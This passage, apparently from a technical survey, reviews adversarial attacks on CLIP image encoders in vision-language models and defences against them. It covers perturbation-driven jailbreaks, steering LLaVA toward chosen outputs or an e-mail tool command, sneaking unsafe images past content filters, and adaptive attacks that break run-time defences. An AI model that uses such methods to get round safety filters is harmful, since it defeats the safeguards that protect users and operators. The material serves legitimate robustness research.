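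The success rate of a transfer attack depends just as much on how carefully the tester sets it up. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack fooled Gemini 3.8 Flash 46% of the time with a badly chosen step length and 87% of the time with a better one.

### Between the file and the encoder

A test can also exaggerate the danger if the perturbation would be lost before reaching the encoder. Saving a picture rounds each value to a whole brightness level, which can erase a change smaller than 1/255. Elsayed and colleagues note that this applies to the best-known adversarial example, a panda that a network labels as a gibbon.

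Resizing can weaken larger perturbations. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height can replace each block of four pixels with their average. If a perturbation raises two of the four by ε and lowers the other two by ε, the changes cancel out. If the signs are random, the average typically changes by ε/2, and if all four pixels change by ε in the same direction, so does the average. Shrinking therefore weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. White-box tests usually perturb the picture at the encoder's input size, so their results may not apply to a large photograph that a service shrinks after upload.

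JPEG compression weakens some attacks much more than others. AnyAttack fooled GPT-4o 42% of the time in Li and colleagues' test without compression, but only 5% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test with compressed images. M-Attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 91%, probably because it relies more on coarse shapes.

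## Can an encoder be trained to resist small perturbations?

Training can make an encoder partly resistant to small perturbations. Briefly training CLIP further on perturbed pictures raises its average zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 from zero to about a third, and encoders trained on perturbed pictures from the start do much better. This training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, and the protection weakens as the perturbations grow.

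### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training picture and y its label. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. For each batch, the training program runs a few rounds of PGD to find a perturbation δ that raises the loss on each picture. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. The next batch needs new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

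Danskin's theorem justifies holding δ fixed because, under mild conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the worst δ. PGD only approximates the worst δ, so training doesn't guarantee that the network is robust, and researchers have to measure its robustness by attacking it.

Each round of PGD takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds takes roughly 11 times as much. This is a serious obstacle for a model trained on 400 million pictures, so most researchers fine-tune the finished CLIP instead of training from scratch. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only about 0.2% of CLIP's original computation because they went through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures twice, with ten rounds of PGD each time.

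### TeCoA: training against a list of labels

Mao and colleagues proposed the first such method for CLIP in 2023. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) freezes the text encoder and treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier. With fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) as the score for label k, the loss is

L(x, y) = −log [ exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp fₖ(x) ]

For each picture, PGD searches for the small perturbation that raises this loss the most. Adversarial training then adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. The encoder learns to place a perturbed picture of a dog closer to "A photo of a dog" than to the other 999 sentences.

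Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. It involves only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so training can badly distort the embedding in directions that matter for other labels. It also ignores the lengths of the embeddings, so training could multiply each picture's embedding by a different positive number without changing the loss. That matters for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use features without scaling them to length 1. A developer could deal with the changed lengths by retraining the connecting layer, but the distorted directions are harder to repair.

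### FARE: keeping the original embedding

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose instead, uses neither labels nor text. With φ₀ for the original, frozen CLIP encoder and φ for the copy in training, the loss is

L(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

The new encoder φ is trained to give a perturbed picture the same embedding that the original CLIP encoder φ₀ gave the unperturbed one. Since δ = 0 is among the allowed perturbations, a low loss also means that φ(x) stays near φ₀(x) for unperturbed pictures. Software built for the old encoder should therefore work with the new one.

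For zero-shot classification, this argument has a precise form. Write a for φ₀(x), b for φ(x) and u for a sentence's embedding scaled to length 1. The change in cosine similarity is

| u · ( b/‖b‖ − a/‖a‖ ) | ≤ ‖ b/‖b‖ − a/‖a‖ ‖

because u has length 1. Going from b/‖b‖ to a/‖a‖ by way of b/‖a‖ splits the right-hand side into two steps. The step from b/‖b‖ to b/‖a‖ has length | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ | / ‖a‖, which is at most ‖b − a‖/‖a‖, and the step from b/‖a‖ to a/‖a‖ has length exactly ‖b − a‖/‖a‖. The same argument works with a and b exchanged, so

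change in cosine ≤ min( 2/‖a‖, 2/‖b‖ ) · ‖b − a‖

This holds for every sentence, including labels nobody thought of during training. It also holds if b is the embedding of a perturbed picture.

The bound is a weak guarantee, though. CLIP can turn a difference of 0.03 in cosine into a confident answer, and ruling out a change that large would require the embedding to move by less than 1.5% of its length. Training at 4/255 moved the embeddings of unperturbed ImageNet pictures by about 6.9 (the square root of the average squared distance, 47.6), which is less than 1.5% only if the embeddings are longer than about 460. Measurements give stronger evidence for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 904 for plain CLIP and 82 for FARE. For TeCoA, it was 293 even on unperturbed pictures.

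The bound also doesn't cover the patch vectors that LLaVA uses as input, since FARE trains only the summary vector. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including the patch vectors, but this took more memory and computation and didn't improve the results.

If a vision-language model's developers have updated its encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the model is finished, with the updated encoder as φ₀.

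### Gains and costs

The number after each name below is the perturbation budget used in training, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255. The last three columns are averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, unchanged | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
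| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, but much worse on unchanged pictures from other datasets. Training either method with the larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by about six points and raises accuracy under perturbations of 4/255 by 5 to 12 points.

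FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 is not evidence that it is more robust, because most of the lead comes from PCAM, a set of tissue scans with two possible answers. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on unchanged PCAM scans and 50.2% at both budgets, which is what a classifier would score if it gave the same answer every time. Perturbations can't change such a classifier's answer, but it is useless. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4. FARE's advantage is on unchanged pictures.

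The losses also vary widely between datasets. On STL-10's ten easy classes, FARE-4 scores 96.0% on unchanged pictures and 74.4% on pictures perturbed by up to 4/255. At identifying car models, it scores 63.8% and 12.7%. On unchanged satellite images, it scores 18.3%, compared with CLIP's 62.6%, which makes it nearly useless for that task. One plausible reason for the trade-off is that training against perturbations removes the accuracy that came from what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Telling two similar cars apart may depend on these features more than telling a ship from a horse does.

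Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many pictures an attacker has altered. If a share p of them carries a perturbation of 2/255, plain CLIP and FARE-4 are equally accurate when

73.1 (1 − p) = 61.1 (1 − p) + 45.9 p

which gives p ≈ 21%. For FARE-2, it is 12%. Few services face attacks on that scale. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and an operator who worries about a handful of planted pictures may accept many extra ordinary mistakes to stop them.

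Using FARE-4 as the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, without retraining the language model or the connecting layer, lowered the caption score on unchanged COCO pictures from 115.5 to 102.4 and accuracy on VQAv2 questions from 74.5% to 68.3%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were present, and its F1 score on a test of such hallucinations fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE-4 and to 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

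### Blocking a sentence is easier than keeping an answer right

At 4/255, targeted attacks on LLaVA by Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded every time with plain CLIP, but never in 150 trials with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4. With FARE-2, they succeeded three times.

Untargeted attacks at the same budget still made LLaVA with FARE-4 much less accurate. Its caption score fell from 102.4 on unchanged pictures to 40.9, and its accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 68.3% to 30.5%. As with the jailbreaks that failed to transfer, making the model produce one particular output is much harder than making it give any wrong description. The targeted test also counts any output other than the attacker's target as a successful defence, including a wrong caption.

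*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low attack success rate can be a misleading sign of robustness. It reports caption quality during targeted attacks as well as whether the target sentence appeared. At 16/255, the attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time on LLaVA with FARE-4 and only 26.7% of the time with TeCoA-4, although TeCoA-4 had given the worse captions at 4/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to write without regard to the picture, which would make it hard to steer with an altered picture but also not very useful.

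Robust encoders also make jailbreaks less effective, where the attacker again needs a specific kind of output. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts. With plain CLIP, 12 prompts worked when paired with an unperturbed image and 24 when paired with an image perturbed by up to 16/255. With FARE-4, the numbers were 13 and 15. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreaks may be developed.

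### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet trains an encoder on perturbed pictures from only a thousand categories. Wang and colleagues instead trained a CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, from the start on perturbed versions of about a billion web pictures. In each batch, they perturbed the pictures to match the wrong captions, then trained the encoder to match them to the right ones. The text encoder had already been trained in the ordinary way and stayed frozen.

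Training began with small images to reduce computation. The encoder processed 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two rounds of PGD, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three, then 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips and used over 2,000 times as many samples as FARE.

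The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for accuracy on unchanged pictures, followed by accuracy at 4/255. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that people label easily but an ordinary classifier got wrong.

| Dataset | CLIP | FARE-4 | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Models of car | 79.4% / 0% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Pets | 93.6% / 0% | 87.1% / 50.8% | 92.1% / 78.6% |
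| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| Satellite images | 61.4% / 0% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

The result for cars shows that a model can make fine distinctions and still resist perturbations. FARE's poor result on cars reflects a lack of varied training data at least as much as any unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Both models still fail on satellite images.

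Wang and colleagues report little to no loss of performance on clean data, but their comparison favors ΔCLIP. It is a larger network than the CLIP and FARE encoders in the table, takes larger images than FARE-4 and was trained on different data. An ordinary encoder with the same advantages might well beat it on clean images. A fair comparison would use an otherwise identical encoder trained without perturbations.

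### Robust encoders in vision-language models

In a later study that controls for size, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5. One of them, AdvXLCLIP-L, was adversarially pretrained at web scale but has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder that LLaVA normally uses. Since AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't reproduce CLIP's embedding, the researchers had to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with it. They also retrained FARE at LLaVA's full image resolution.

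The table shows average caption scores on two datasets and average accuracy on four sets of questions. The simple attack uses one correct caption or answer, and the strong attack is Schlarmann and colleagues' multi-stage attack.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, unchanged | Captions, simple attack at 8/255 | Captions, strong attack at 8/255 | Questions, unchanged | Questions, strong attack at 8/255 |
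|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L loses about four points on captioning, a third of FARE-4's loss, and scores three times as high as FARE-4 under the strong attack. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker result to its need to stay close to CLIP's original embedding. That may be part of the reason, but the two encoders also trained on vastly different numbers of perturbed images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Training FARE at web scale would separate them.

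Scale isn't enough without the right kind of training. AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXLCLIP-L, had extra adversarial training as an ImageNet classifier after its web-scale pretraining. Its caption score under the strong attack was 34.4, lower than the smaller encoder's 41.6. An encoder that had trained adversarially on ImageNet alone managed 7.3. Training LLaVA around each candidate is expensive, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheap test. They fit a single matrix W that maps the robust encoder's output φᵣ(x) to CLIP's output φ₀(x) by minimising

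1 − cos( φ₀(x), W φᵣ(x) )

and then attack zero-shot classification with the mapped embeddings. Encoders that did well in this test also did well in LLaVA.

The last row of the table adds adversarial training of the language model and connecting layer, using perturbations that raise the loss on LLaVA's answers. This helps a little if the encoder is already robust. With plain CLIP, the caption score on unchanged pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and both scores under the strong attack were zero. Wang and colleagues had tried the same thing a year earlier, and their model stopped working entirely. The training probably fails because a language model can't learn to read features that a perturbation has already scrambled, so it mostly learns to rely less on the picture.

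The two teams disagree about whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. Wang and colleagues updated it slowly. For their most robust version, VQAv2 accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder lowered the caption score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they kept it frozen.

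Both teams worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Their results show what is possible with that design, but it is still unknown how much a robust encoder would reduce the performance of a leading 2026 model.

### Wording and typing errors

A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text, and an attacker may be able to change either. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues apply FARE's idea to the text encoder. Their method, LEAF, changes one character in a caption and trains the encoder to give the altered caption the same embedding as the original.

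Swapping letters has no useful gradient, so LEAF searches for a harmful change in two steps. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves it most. It rejects changes that create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning. Without that rule, the new text encoder matched the image encoder much less well, and clean ImageNet accuracy dropped to 65.5%, from 74.7% with the original text encoder.

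When CLIP sorted news stories by topic, an attacker who could change one character lowered its accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. With a LEAF text encoder and a FARE image encoder, accuracy was 78.0% on unchanged text and 63.2% under attack, and ImageNet accuracy under image perturbations of up to 2/255 was 46.0%. Used alone, each robust encoder protected only against attacks on its own type of input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter a picture and its text together.

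The wording of the text also matters when only the picture is perturbed. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to "A photo of a {label}". Similarity to that sentence always fell, but only 64.8% of the perturbed pictures became less similar to richer descriptions written by a language model, and some became more similar. An encoder trained against one fixed sentence therefore sees perturbations that are partly specific to that sentence, and an attacker who averages over many descriptions can find others.

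To address this, they also average over descriptions during training, using the five that best match each label. Against PGD at 1/255, average accuracy on 15 datasets was 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. Against the stronger AutoAttack, the lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2 (30.1% versus 28.9%). The improvement is small, and these tests used a small CLIP encoder and a quarter of the perturbation limit used to train FARE-4.

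### Judging similarity and filtering images

Robust training improves results on unchanged pictures in one task, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. In Croce and colleagues' test, FARE raised CLIP ViT-B/32's agreement with human judgement from 85.1% to 91.1% on unchanged pictures, and from 0.0% to 71.8% under attack at 4/255. DINO improved slightly on unchanged pictures, from 90.2% to 90.9%, and reached 72.2% under attack. This makes sense if robust training removes patterns that people can't see, since those patterns can't have influenced the human judgements.

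Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They started from a grey picture and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. The result was noise with plain CLIP, but a recognisable picture of the same subject with the FARE version.

A better measure of similarity is useful for content filters, which can compare an upload with pictures already labelled safe or unsafe. People may perturb unsafe pictures to get them past such a filter. Croce and colleagues simulated this attack at 8/255, and accuracy was 75% with a FARE encoder but below 40% with the alternatives, including the original CLIP. On unperturbed pictures, the FARE encoder did nearly as well as the others, which scored above 90%. An error rate of one in four under attack is still too high for a filter that works alone, particularly if uploaders can try again.

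### Where the resistance ends

FARE's protection weakens quickly against perturbations larger than those it was trained on, but published results differ on how quickly. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues got LLaVA with FARE-4 to produce a chosen sentence in only 1.7% of trials, while Malik and colleagues report that such attacks largely succeed. Malik and colleagues used twice as many optimisation steps (10,000 instead of 5,000), a version of FARE that they had retrained for larger images, and different target sentences, any of which could explain the gap. The number of steps would be the most worrying explanation, because it would mean that the 1.7% mostly reflects an attack that stopped too early.

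At 16/255, even the best of Wang and colleagues' models produced the attacker's sentence in two of 60 trials (3.3%). When the target was a command for an e-mail tool, the model never produced the command, but its caption score fell to 42.1, from 113.9 at 4/255.

All these encoders were trained against perturbations with a limit on the largest change to any single value. Some of the protection carries over to perturbations with a limit on Euclidean length. Croce and colleagues allowed a length of 3, which is enough to turn three pixels from black to white or to change many pixels slightly. In the similarity test, the small FARE encoder scored 70.6% at this length, about the same as at 4/255, but the larger ViT-L/14 version fell from 65.4% at 4/255 to 52.2%. On a second dataset, made of small, distorted image patches, the larger encoder scored 14.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at length 3, where guessing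 would score 50%.

This kind of training does not prepare an encoder for a visible patch, such as a printed sticker in the scene, which changes few pixels but can change each of them completely. Turning a square of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white is a change with a Euclidean length of about 87, some 29 times what Croce and colleagues allowed, and it exceeds a per-pixel limit of 4/255 by a factor of more than 60. None of the results above is evidence that an encoder resists patches.

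Robust training can even make an encoder less accurate on difficult, unperturbed images. FARE-4 lost about two thirds of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 models on ImageNet-A photographs, photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them, and generated pictures with confusing content. Robust CLIP encoders often did worse than ordinary ones, averaging 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the objects with misleading words. SigLIP 2, which has had no robust training, did best overall. Fine-tuning with FARE could therefore make a product less reliable if its users mostly take bad photographs and rarely face attackers.

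### Do commercial models use robust encoders?

None of these studies names a product from a major provider that uses a robust encoder. These providers keep their encoders secret, so one could be using a robust encoder without saying so.

Published attacks on commercial models give weak evidence about whether their encoders were trained to resist small perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed pictures by up to 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo with plain CLIP, then gave them to LLaVA with FARE-4. The caption score was 108.8, so the perturbations had essentially no effect. M-Attack-V2 is a much better transfer attack, but it succeeds against Grok 4.7 on more than half of the pictures at the same budget, which still makes it hard to believe that Grok's encoder was effectively trained against small perturbations. GPT-6 Astra resists the attack better, but this doesn't show that it had such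 training, since its encoder may merely differ from the surrogates.

The computing cost of fine-tuning can't be the main obstacle for a large provider. A more likely obstacle is the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, and Schlarmann and colleagues remark that most users are unwilling to give up ordinary performance for robustness. Adversarial pretraining at web scale reduces that loss, but a provider would have to retrain its encoder from scratch.

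## Can perturbed images be cleaned, detected or ruled out at run time?

Run-time defences can restore much of CLIP's accuracy against attackers who don't know about them, but very little against attackers who do. Several raise accuracy under perturbations of 4/255 from zero to between 20% and 80%. In tests of three of them, accuracy was between 1% and 18% when the attacker took the defence into account. Certification can rule out attacks completely, but only for perturbations far smaller than the ones attackers use.

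Operators like these defences because they can add them to an existing encoder without retraining it. In return, every picture takes longer to process.

### Compression, resizing and blurring

The defence that takes the least compute alters each picture slightly before encoding it, which is meant to destroy the perturbation but keep the content. JPEG compression stopped most adversarial illusions on ImageBind until the attackers accounted for compression when optimising their perturbations.

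*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested eight filters against an attack called VISTA on two commercial models. VISTA covers parts of a picture to find which regions matter most to a chatbot's description, then concentrates the perturbation there. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on 50 pictures after each filter.

| Filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
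|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 94% | 90% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90% | 96% |
| Resizing to 512 by 512 | 92% | 96% |
| Resizing to 768 by 768 | 90% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Each picture accounts for two percentage points, so the results show no clear effect from compression or resizing. Resizing was unlikely to help because the attack works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and enlarging them discards nothing. Averaging, which blurs the picture, worked best because it cancels fine patterns that alternate between lighter and darker. More than half of the attacks still succeeded, even though VISTA was not optimised against any of these filters. An attacker who expected blurring could optimise for it, as the ImageBind attackers did for JPEG. Blurring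 also removes fine print and other detail that users may need.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 perturbed pictures by hand to the websites of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The same version of the attack had an average success rate of 79% on these models in their main test, so they may have picked strong examples. Even so, any processing the websites apply to uploads doesn't reliably remove the perturbations.

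### Why a defence can look strong and be weak

PGD needs a useful gradient, and many defences spoil the gradient without removing the vulnerability. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

A defence can make gradients unreliable for an attacker in several ways. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and very small changes to the input usually leave the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a defence crops or rotates the picture at random, the gradient for one random version may be wrong for the next. If it uses a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. In each case, perturbations that fool the system may still exist,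 but plain PGD can't find them.

An adaptive attack repairs the gradient. Write D for the defence and r for its random choices. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

average over r of L( φ(Dᵣ(x + δ)), y )

The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attacker handles rounding by running the real defence forwards but using the derivative of a smooth approximation for the gradient. For a filter D whose output looks much like its input, the approximation can be as crude as D(x) ≈ x.

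A defence therefore needs testing against an attack designed to defeat it. Accuracy under ordinary PGD mostly measures how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, uses such a model as a filter. It first mixes the uploaded picture x with Gaussian noise n,

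xₛ = √(1 − s) · x + √s · n

where s sets the amount of noise, and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. The noise drowns out the perturbation but leaves large shapes recognisable, and the model fills in natural-looking detail. With too little noise, part of the perturbation survives. With too much, the model starts to invent content.

Removing the noise takes many passes through a large network. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that adds noise gradually, with the stopping point set separately for each image. It needs much less noise than the fixed amount DiffPure uses.

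Adaptive attacks have broken diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure in the LanguageBind test described earlier. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers compute the gradient through the whole denoising chain, one segment at a time so that the computation fits in memory. The survey says nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks CoDefend, a purifier for multimodal models, but it calls the question unaddressed, so the lack of a published break is not evidence that CoDefend is secure.

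*CLIPure* (2025) cleans the embedding instead of the pixels, so it doesn't need to generate an image. It reports 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 95.2% on unchanged images. CIFAR-10 has only ten easy classes, but 88.0% is still remarkably high for an encoder without robust training. An independent adaptive attack should confirm the result before anyone relies on the method.

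### Attacking the attack

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes test-time counterattack (TTC), which uses CLIP's own encoder to undo a perturbation.

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length: τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as normal and classify it with the noise still in it.
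3. If τ is lower, run a few rounds of PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from where it is, again within 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all rounds, giving later rounds more weight, and classify the result.

The threshold relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. Slight noise moves the embedding of a perturbed picture less than that of a normal one, while stronger noise moves it disproportionately more. The counterattack has no information about the correct label, so it only moves the embedding away from its current position, on the assumption that this position is wrong for a perturbed picture.

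Across 16 datasets, TTC raised the accuracy of the small CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder on pictures perturbed at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on unchanged pictures fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, with five rounds of counterattack instead of two, accuracy on perturbed pictures rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, but accuracy on unchanged pictures fell further. On ImageNet it dropped from 59.7% to 34.0%, so the noise test must have mistaken many unchanged pictures for perturbed ones.

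In the same comparison, FARE scored only 3.7% at 4/255, but this understates what adversarial fine-tuning can do. Xing and colleagues had trained that version on Tiny ImageNet, a small dataset, with two rounds of PGD per picture. Schlarmann and colleagues' own FARE-4, a larger encoder trained on the full ImageNet, kept 32.4% on its 13 datasets. Later papers on run-time defences repeat the weak baseline, so their claims to beat fine-tuning need the same correction.

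The attackers in these tests had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Running the attack for longer removes much of the gain. On pictures of food, TTC kept 17.9% accuracy under 10 rounds of PGD at 4/255. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) used 100 rounds and measured 3.6%.

Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack in an appendix but give no results for it. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, ran adaptive attacks on TTC using six datasets, and TTC's average accuracy at 4/255 fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

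### Combining several views

Other defences compare or combine altered copies of a picture, because small rotations, crops and colour changes often weaken a perturbation.

*R-TPT* (2025) makes such copies and adjusts the text prompt instead of the picture. For each copy, CLIP assigns a probability pₖ to every label k, and R-TPT changes the prompt to reduce the entropy

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is low when the model is confident. It then averages the predictions, with more weight on copies that seem reliable. In Su and Balogh's test with 64 copies per picture, R-TPT kept 33.0% accuracy at 4/255 over 13 datasets and lost about two points on unchanged pictures. It took 916 seconds to process 1,000 pictures, compared with 3.6 seconds for plain CLIP and 20.7 for TTC. A service with many uploads could hardly afford that.

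Kim and Um's method, MAC, is much faster than R-TPT. It makes one altered copy of the image, runs a counterattack on both versions, and strengthens or weakens each counterattack according to how much the embedding changes when that version is altered further. In their test, MAC took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 6.73 for R-TPT and 0.06 for plain CLIP.

Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, needs no gradients. *AGC* (2026) points out that TTC, R-TPT and several similar defences need them, which accounts for part of the computation they require. ATAC flips or rotates the picture in five ways and records how the embedding shifts each time. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, it treats the picture as perturbed and corrects the embedding along their average.

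ATAC's average accuracy was 80.9% under attack at 4/255, against 60.2% on unchanged pictures. The higher accuracy under attack is suspicious, because a real worst-case attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. Su and Balogh found that the attack was revealing the correct label. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from that label, so a defence that reverses the push finds it more easily than it would in the original picture.

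ATAC's accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7% when the attack budget was raised to 127.5/255. An attacker with that budget could turn every picture into the same plain grey, which no defence could classify, but the PGD attack didn't find this solution. When the attack instead aimed for a specific wrong label at 4/255, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

The next table shows how each defence performed against attacks that took it into account. Both studies used the small ViT-B/32 encoder, with 4/255 as the standard budget. The first two rows are averages over six datasets and the last over ten.

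| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.3% | Su and Balogh |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% | Su and Balogh |
| MAC | 45.2% | 17.5% | Kim and Um |

All three defences lost more than half of their apparent robustness. MAC did best, but a better adaptive attack might lower its score further. R-TPT scored 36.2% in the same test, but the attack was designed to defeat MAC, so this score doesn't measure how well R-TPT would resist one designed against it.

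The results of a newer method call for the same caution. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) adjust the strength of the correction for each image, based on the difference between how far weak and strong noise move its embedding. Accuracy stayed at about 60% for every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255. However, they computed the perturbations on plain CLIP, before applying the defence. An attacker who knows the defence should do more damage at 16/255 than at 1/255, so the constant accuracy probably reflects the limits of the attack.

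### Detecting perturbed images

An operator can reject suspicious pictures instead of repairing them. Most of the methods above contain a detector, such as TTC's noise test. *TTP* (2025) detects perturbed pictures by adding a border and measuring how much the embedding changes, since this change differs between clean and perturbed pictures.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector into the encoder. The method uses 1,000 pictures and their perturbed versions to measure the average change that perturbations cause in one middle layer's activations. It then edits that layer's weights, without any training, so that a change in this direction produces a strong signal in a direction that ordinary pictures hardly use. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the system makes three small corrections to the picture before classifying it. The defence raised average accuracy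 against perturbations of 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3% over 16 datasets, and ran up to 5.7 times as fast as comparable defences. An attacker with the edited weights could add the signal to the loss and look for perturbations that don't trigger it.

Avoiding detection restricts an attacker. One of Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks, designed to keep ATAC's correction from switching on, left accuracy at 24.3%. Another, which let the correction run and optimised through it, reduced accuracy to 7.2%.

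Another option is to compare the outputs of two encoders. The second should differ from the first in training and architecture, because systems built on CLIP often make the same mistake. It also helps if the attacker doesn't know what the second encoder is, because one perturbation can fool two known encoders at once.

False alarms limit every detector. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is perturbed, and a detector catches 95% of perturbed images but flags 2% of normal ones. It will raise about 200 false alarms for each real attack. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers a second automatic check, but not if it blocks the user.

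### Randomized smoothing

Certification avoids the contest between defences and attacks by proving that no perturbation within a stated size can change the answer. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing. It classifies many copies of a picture x, each with fresh Gaussian noise n of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label k that maximises P( f(x + n) = k )

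where f is the ordinary classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the first tight guarantee for this method. If the top label has probability p, and p is more than one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

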